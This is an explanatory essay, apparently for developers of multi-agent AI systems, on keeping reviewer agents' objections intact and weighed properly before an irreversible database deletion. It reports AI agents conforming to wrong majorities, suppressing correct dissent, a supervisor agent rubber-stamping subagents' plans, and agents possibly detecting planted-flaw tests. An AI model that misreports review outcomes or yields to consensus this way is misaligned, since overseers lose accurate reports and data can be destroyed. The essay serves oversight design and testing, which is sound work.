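value of a review = (chance of finding a real flaw × cost of missing it) − (chance of a false alarm × cost of investigating it) − cost of the review

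With the figures used earlier, a candid reviewer finds a real flaw 24% of the time (80% of the 30% of plans that are flawed) and raises a false alarm 7% of the time (10% of the 70% that are sound). Suppose a review costs $5 and a false alarm costs $200 to investigate. If a flaw would cost $10,000 in lost records, the review saves about $2,380 on average. If the flaw would cost only $50 to fix, the review loses $7 on average.

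A reviewer that objects to everything would raise a false alarm 70% of the time, at an average cost of $140. That is affordable before an irreversible deletion but wasteful for most other steps. The calculation assumes that the only loss from a false alarm is time. The cost could be much higher if the deciding agent responds by making a sound plan worse.

A reviewer also becomes less useful as the model doing the work improves. When Anthropic's engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the builder could reliably do more tasks alone. The evaluator was unnecessary for those tasks, but it still caught missing features on harder ones. Anthropic also tells developers to watch for Claude Fable 5.2 starting more subagents than a task needs, so a standing instruction to "get another review if in doubt" could become expensive.

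## How to make objections reach and move the deciding agent

If one of the five reviewers notices that nobody has ever restored a backup and objects to the plan, the deciding agent may still never read the objection or may give it too little weight. Simply making the agent more responsive to criticism is not a safe fix, because some criticism is mistaken.

### Keeping the objection intact

The best evidence for a fixed report format is Sun and colleagues' handoff experiment, in which a form with a place for each part of a warning kept far more warnings intact than repeated summarising did. A review form could work similarly, with a required field for the strongest objection to the plan. Every review would then contain an objection, as with a devil's advocate, so the deciding agent could learn nothing from its presence alone. The reviewer should therefore also have to state on the form whether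 the objection is serious enough to stop the plan. A reviewer might answer no for "the user may want more notice" and yes for "nobody has restored a backup".

Later summaries can then omit the objection, because they can leave out minority views just for being rare. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models' summaries of 1,000 people's opinions represented those who thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariff policy, the summaries represented these people less well than the others, which the paper attributes to their small number. A summary of five reviews could just as easily leave out an objection that only one of them raised.

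In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases handled by teams of medical agents. A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of them. The rate was below 4% when the teams first combined their opinions and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds, though the cases that needed more rounds may have been harder. In one case, the agent playing a radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the final answer followed two other agents that judged them normal.

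Disagreement can also disappear when everyone votes the same way. In another case, three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the agent that combined their views called this a difference in terminology. An automated auditor counted the failures, and it was somewhat too strict. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures it had flagged, across all types, and rejected 48.

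A developer can avoid the loss by having ordinary software, rather than a model, copy each objection word for word into the deciding agent's context, and again after every compaction. With a limit of 100 words each, five objections would take up at most 500 words. None of the experiments described here tested this, but Sun and colleagues' repaired handoffs suggest that a complete warning can work if it reaches the deciding agent.

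Serious objections should also go directly to a person. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to look at how the agents voted and why some dissented before relying on a team's answer, though they did not test whether this helps. The software should send the objections automatically, because a deciding agent that underrates an objection probably won't pass it on.

This route has to be limited to a few cases, because even candid reviewers often object to sound plans, and a user who gets a message about every objection will soon stop reading the messages. In the migration, the software could contact the user only when a reviewer warns of permanent data loss and the agents cannot settle the point themselves.

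### One objection against four approvals

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested agents in a position much like the deciding agent's. Each agent read a question and five peers' answers and reasons, then gave the final answer. The researchers secretly told zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the six models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

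Most models resisted one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A model trained to reason before answering was similarly vulnerable.

Resisting one or two wrong peers does not necessarily show good judgment, because an agent that simply followed the majority would do the same. If these models were following the majority, they would also reject a lone objector who was right. Ko and colleagues did not test this inference, because they measured resistance to bad advice rather than the ability to recognise one good objection. Their closest test was a group with four misleading peers and one honest one, but the honest peer could also be wrong.

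Longer arguments and more capable peers had more influence. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B fell by about ten percentage points on social-bias questions whose text contained the answer. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did worse when its misleading peers ran on the 14B model than when they ran on the 7B model. A short objection from a less capable reviewer might therefore have less influence than long approvals from more capable ones. Giving all reports the same length limit would remove the disadvantage in length.

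A lone dissenter is right often enough to deserve a hearing. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents, running on models from three companies, debate 1,754 questions. The agents ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those cases, or 25.5%. A majority vote would lose those 175 correct answers, but always siding with the dissenter would choose a wrong answer in the other 511 cases.

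GPT-4o read the debates and decided when to overrule the majority, making 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. A small statistical program did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. It used features of the debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning had received. The researchers tuned the program's cut-off separately for each set of questions, so it might do worse on new questions.

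An objection with a 25% chance of being right is worth investigating, but the deciding agent shouldn't accept all such objections. In the earlier example, a flaw cost $10,000 and investigating an objection cost $200, so the agent should investigate any objection with more than a 2% chance of being right.

### What one ally can do

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often abandoned a correct judgment when everyone else in a group gave the same wrong answer. They did so less often when one other person gave the right answer.

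Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar effect in 23 open models. On a test of general knowledge, the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one 22.8% of the time when the peers were unanimous, and 15.3% when one peer gave the right answer. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had little effect. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports an exception, in which one dissenter among six peers made Qwen2 72B conform more often, 39.9% of the time instead of 30.0%.

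The ally in Asch's experiments supported someone who was already right. But when a deciding agent believes in a flawed plan, a lone objector contradicts the agent as well as the other reviewers. The ally effect would be more relevant if the agent had doubts about the backups before the approvals arrived.

### Comparing evidence instead of counting votes

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare rival solutions only at the step where their reasoning diverged. On school maths problems that most agents got wrong and a minority got right, this method chose the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for an ordinary model acting as judge. When the majority was right, the figures were 97.3% and 89.6%. The researchers had also trained their judge not to favour popular answers, so the comparison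 of steps explains only part of the improvement.

In the migration, one reviewer objects that nobody has restored a backup. The other four approve without mentioning backups, so their approvals contain no evidence about whether anyone has restored one, even though a vote count would show four against one.

The context should also not repeat the approvals. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a single wrong answer with no speaker swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. Six copies of the unattributed answer swayed it 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for six named speakers. If "all reviewers approve" appears in the agent's notes, its task list and a summary, those three lines could influence it like three separate opinions.

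### How to present the objection

Objections should come with their reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between copies of three small open models and measured how far a peer's message shifted the odds between the peer's answer and the model's previous answer. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.8, while the peer's reasoning without the answer multiplied them by about 3.7.

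The same text also had more influence when the prompt labelled it as the model's own earlier answer. The label multiplied the odds by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, while moving the text elsewhere made almost no difference. This suggests letting a fresh session make the final decision about the migration, with the plan labelled "proposed plan" and its author not shown.

Hiding the plan's author, though, might lead an agent to drop its own plan at the first objection. The Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues tested overreacted to disagreement when it could not see its earlier answer.

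Stating a reviewer's track record seems to work better than giving the reviewer an impressive title. In Batra and colleagues' tests, describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions multiplied the odds in favour of its answer by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Describing it as a professor rather than a member of the public multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

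The record should report flaws caught and sound plans objected to separately, as in "caught 8 of 10 known flaws and objected to 1 of 10 sound plans". A single accuracy figure is less informative. If 70% of plans are sound, a reviewer that approves everything is right 70% of the time. The deferential reviewer from the earlier example would be right about 75% of the time and the candid one 87%, although the candid one catches four times as many flaws.

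A developer could also require the deciding agent to write a reasoned reply to each objection, but the reply may not show how the agent decided. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When a model ended up changing its original answer, this forced answer already matched its final one in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the model. When models reconsidered alone, the figure was 12.6% to 35.4%. A written reply is still useful if it gives others something to check, such as "last night's backup restored without errors" rather than "I have considered this risk".

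### Does it help to talk about confidence?

Information about confidence helped in one set of tests and did harm in another. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* measured the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy before and after a user tried to persuade them. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the gap grew from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained a small program to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, and its estimates were off by only 2.3 points after the user's attempt.

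They also compared ways to help models keep correct answers under pressure. Telling a model how confident it was worked better than reminding it to be cautious. Letting the program's estimates directly influence which words the model produced worked better still, but this requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a commercial model usually lack.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 while someone argued for a false claim. This made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, but generally rose for two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

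The results may differ because in the first set of tests the model received an estimate or the software used one directly, while in the second the model had to produce its own. If so, a developer should give the deciding agent a measured figure, such as the share of similar migrations that succeeded, rather than ask it to rate its own confidence. Neither team tested reports from subagents, and the models were small or old.

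### Correction and capitulation

An agent corrects itself when it changes a plan because an objection is right, and capitulates when it changes the plan just because someone objected. A single case may not show which has happened, because an agent can give in to a valid objection without examining it. A tester therefore has to give the agent mistaken objections as well as valid ones.

Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer to a factual question when their peers were unanimously wrong, and how often they accepted a correction when their peers were unanimously right. The researchers then tested ways of making models less conformist. The table shows some of the changes on the general knowledge test, in percentage points.

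| Method | Correct answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect on the answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change the answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Work through the question first (maths and physical sciences) | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Work through the question first (subjects that rely on recall) | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The researchers wrote the instruction about nameable reasons to improve both figures, but it mostly made models more stubborn. Their explanation is that a model with only its own and its peers' answers can lean towards one or the other but can't tell which is right. Working through a maths problem gives it independent evidence. But on difficult science questions, which the models usually got wrong, working through the question first made them less willing to accept corrections.

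Tests that use only mistaken objections can make stubbornness look like good judgment. Huang, Kwak and An found that GPT-4o-mini's resistance to false arguments rose from 60.1% to 95.0% when they told it to maintain correct answers against persuasion. They didn't test true arguments, so the model may have become more resistant to those as well.

Making objections more prominent may also lead an agent to give criticism too much weight, as Kumaran and colleagues' models did, and abandon a sound plan. With the five candid reviewers from the earlier example, an agent that drops a plan after any objection will stop almost every flawed plan, but also 41% of sound ones.

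Suppose the agent checks each objection before acting on it, and the check confirms 90% of real flaws and 5% of mistaken objections. The agent will drop only about 2.5% of sound plans, but about 10% of flawed ones will get through. That may be too many if a flaw could destroy customer records, so if the check is inconclusive, the agent should wait before taking an irreversible step.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

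tianpan.co's *The Supervisor Agent That Rubber-Stamped Its Subagent* describes a team whose supervisor agent approved 97% of its subagents' plans on first review. The team took this as evidence that the subagents were competent. A later security review concluded that the supervisor was in effect marking its own work, because it and the subagents shared a model and most of their instructions. This is a blogger's anecdote, but it illustrates a general problem. An approval rate can't distinguish good plans from blind reviewers.

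A developer can estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by inserting plans with known flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers approve 97 of 100 real plans, object to the other three, and catch only three of ten planted flaws. If all three objections were correct and the reviewers miss real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, about ten of the 100 real plans were flawed and seven of those were approved. If the reviewers had caught eight of the ten planted flaws, the same three objections would imply about four flawed plans, with one approved.

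Ten planted flaws are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Catching 3 of 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, while catching 30 of 100 narrows the range to 21–40%.

The test should also include sound plans, or a reviewer that objects to everything will get a perfect score. The scoring has to check that the reviewer actually found the planted flaw, which the keyword scoring in Fukui's code reviews could not do.

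Tracking each flaw all the way to the decision shows where objections are lost. Suppose reviewers notice seven of ten flaws and report six, five of these reach the deciding agent's context, and only three change its plan. Someone who looked only at the final decisions might replace the reviewers, even though four of the seven flaws they noticed were lost after that.

Tests with planted flaws can give overly favourable results if the flaws are more obvious than real ones, or if the agents can tell they are being tested. Flaws from past incidents are probably more realistic than invented ones. The tests should run on a copy of the database, since some of the flawed plans will be approved.

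### Following one objection through the migration

In the migration, the deciding agent receives five reports of equal length, four of which approve the plan. The third reviewer raises an objection and marks it as serious enough to stop the plan: "Nobody has restored a backup. Do not delete the old database until a test restore succeeds." The software copies the objection unchanged into the deciding agent's context, together with the reviewer's record on planted flaws. It combines the four approvals into one line, including the fact that none of them mentions a test restore.

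The deciding agent then has to investigate before it replies. It restores last night's backup to a spare machine and compares the records with those in the old database. If they match, it can go ahead with the plan and cite the result in its reply.

If the restore fails, the agent should postpone the deletion, but it can still copy the records and switch the website to the new database. Abandoning the whole migration would be an overcorrection, because the objection applies only to the deletion. If the agent lacks the access to run the test, the software sends the objection to the user, and the old database stays in place until someone has run the test.

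Some objections can't be settled with a quick test, such as a reviewer's concern that a week is too short to keep the old database. The agent can still compare the costs. If another month of storage costs $50 and a missing record could cost thousands, the agent can keep the database longer without deciding who is right.

The developer can later test the whole arrangement with two copies of the migration, one with a backup that restores correctly and one with a damaged backup. A reviewer raises the same objection in both, word for word. An agent that gives in will postpone the deletion both times, and a stubborn one will go ahead both times. An agent that checks the backup will postpone the deletion only when the backup is damaged.
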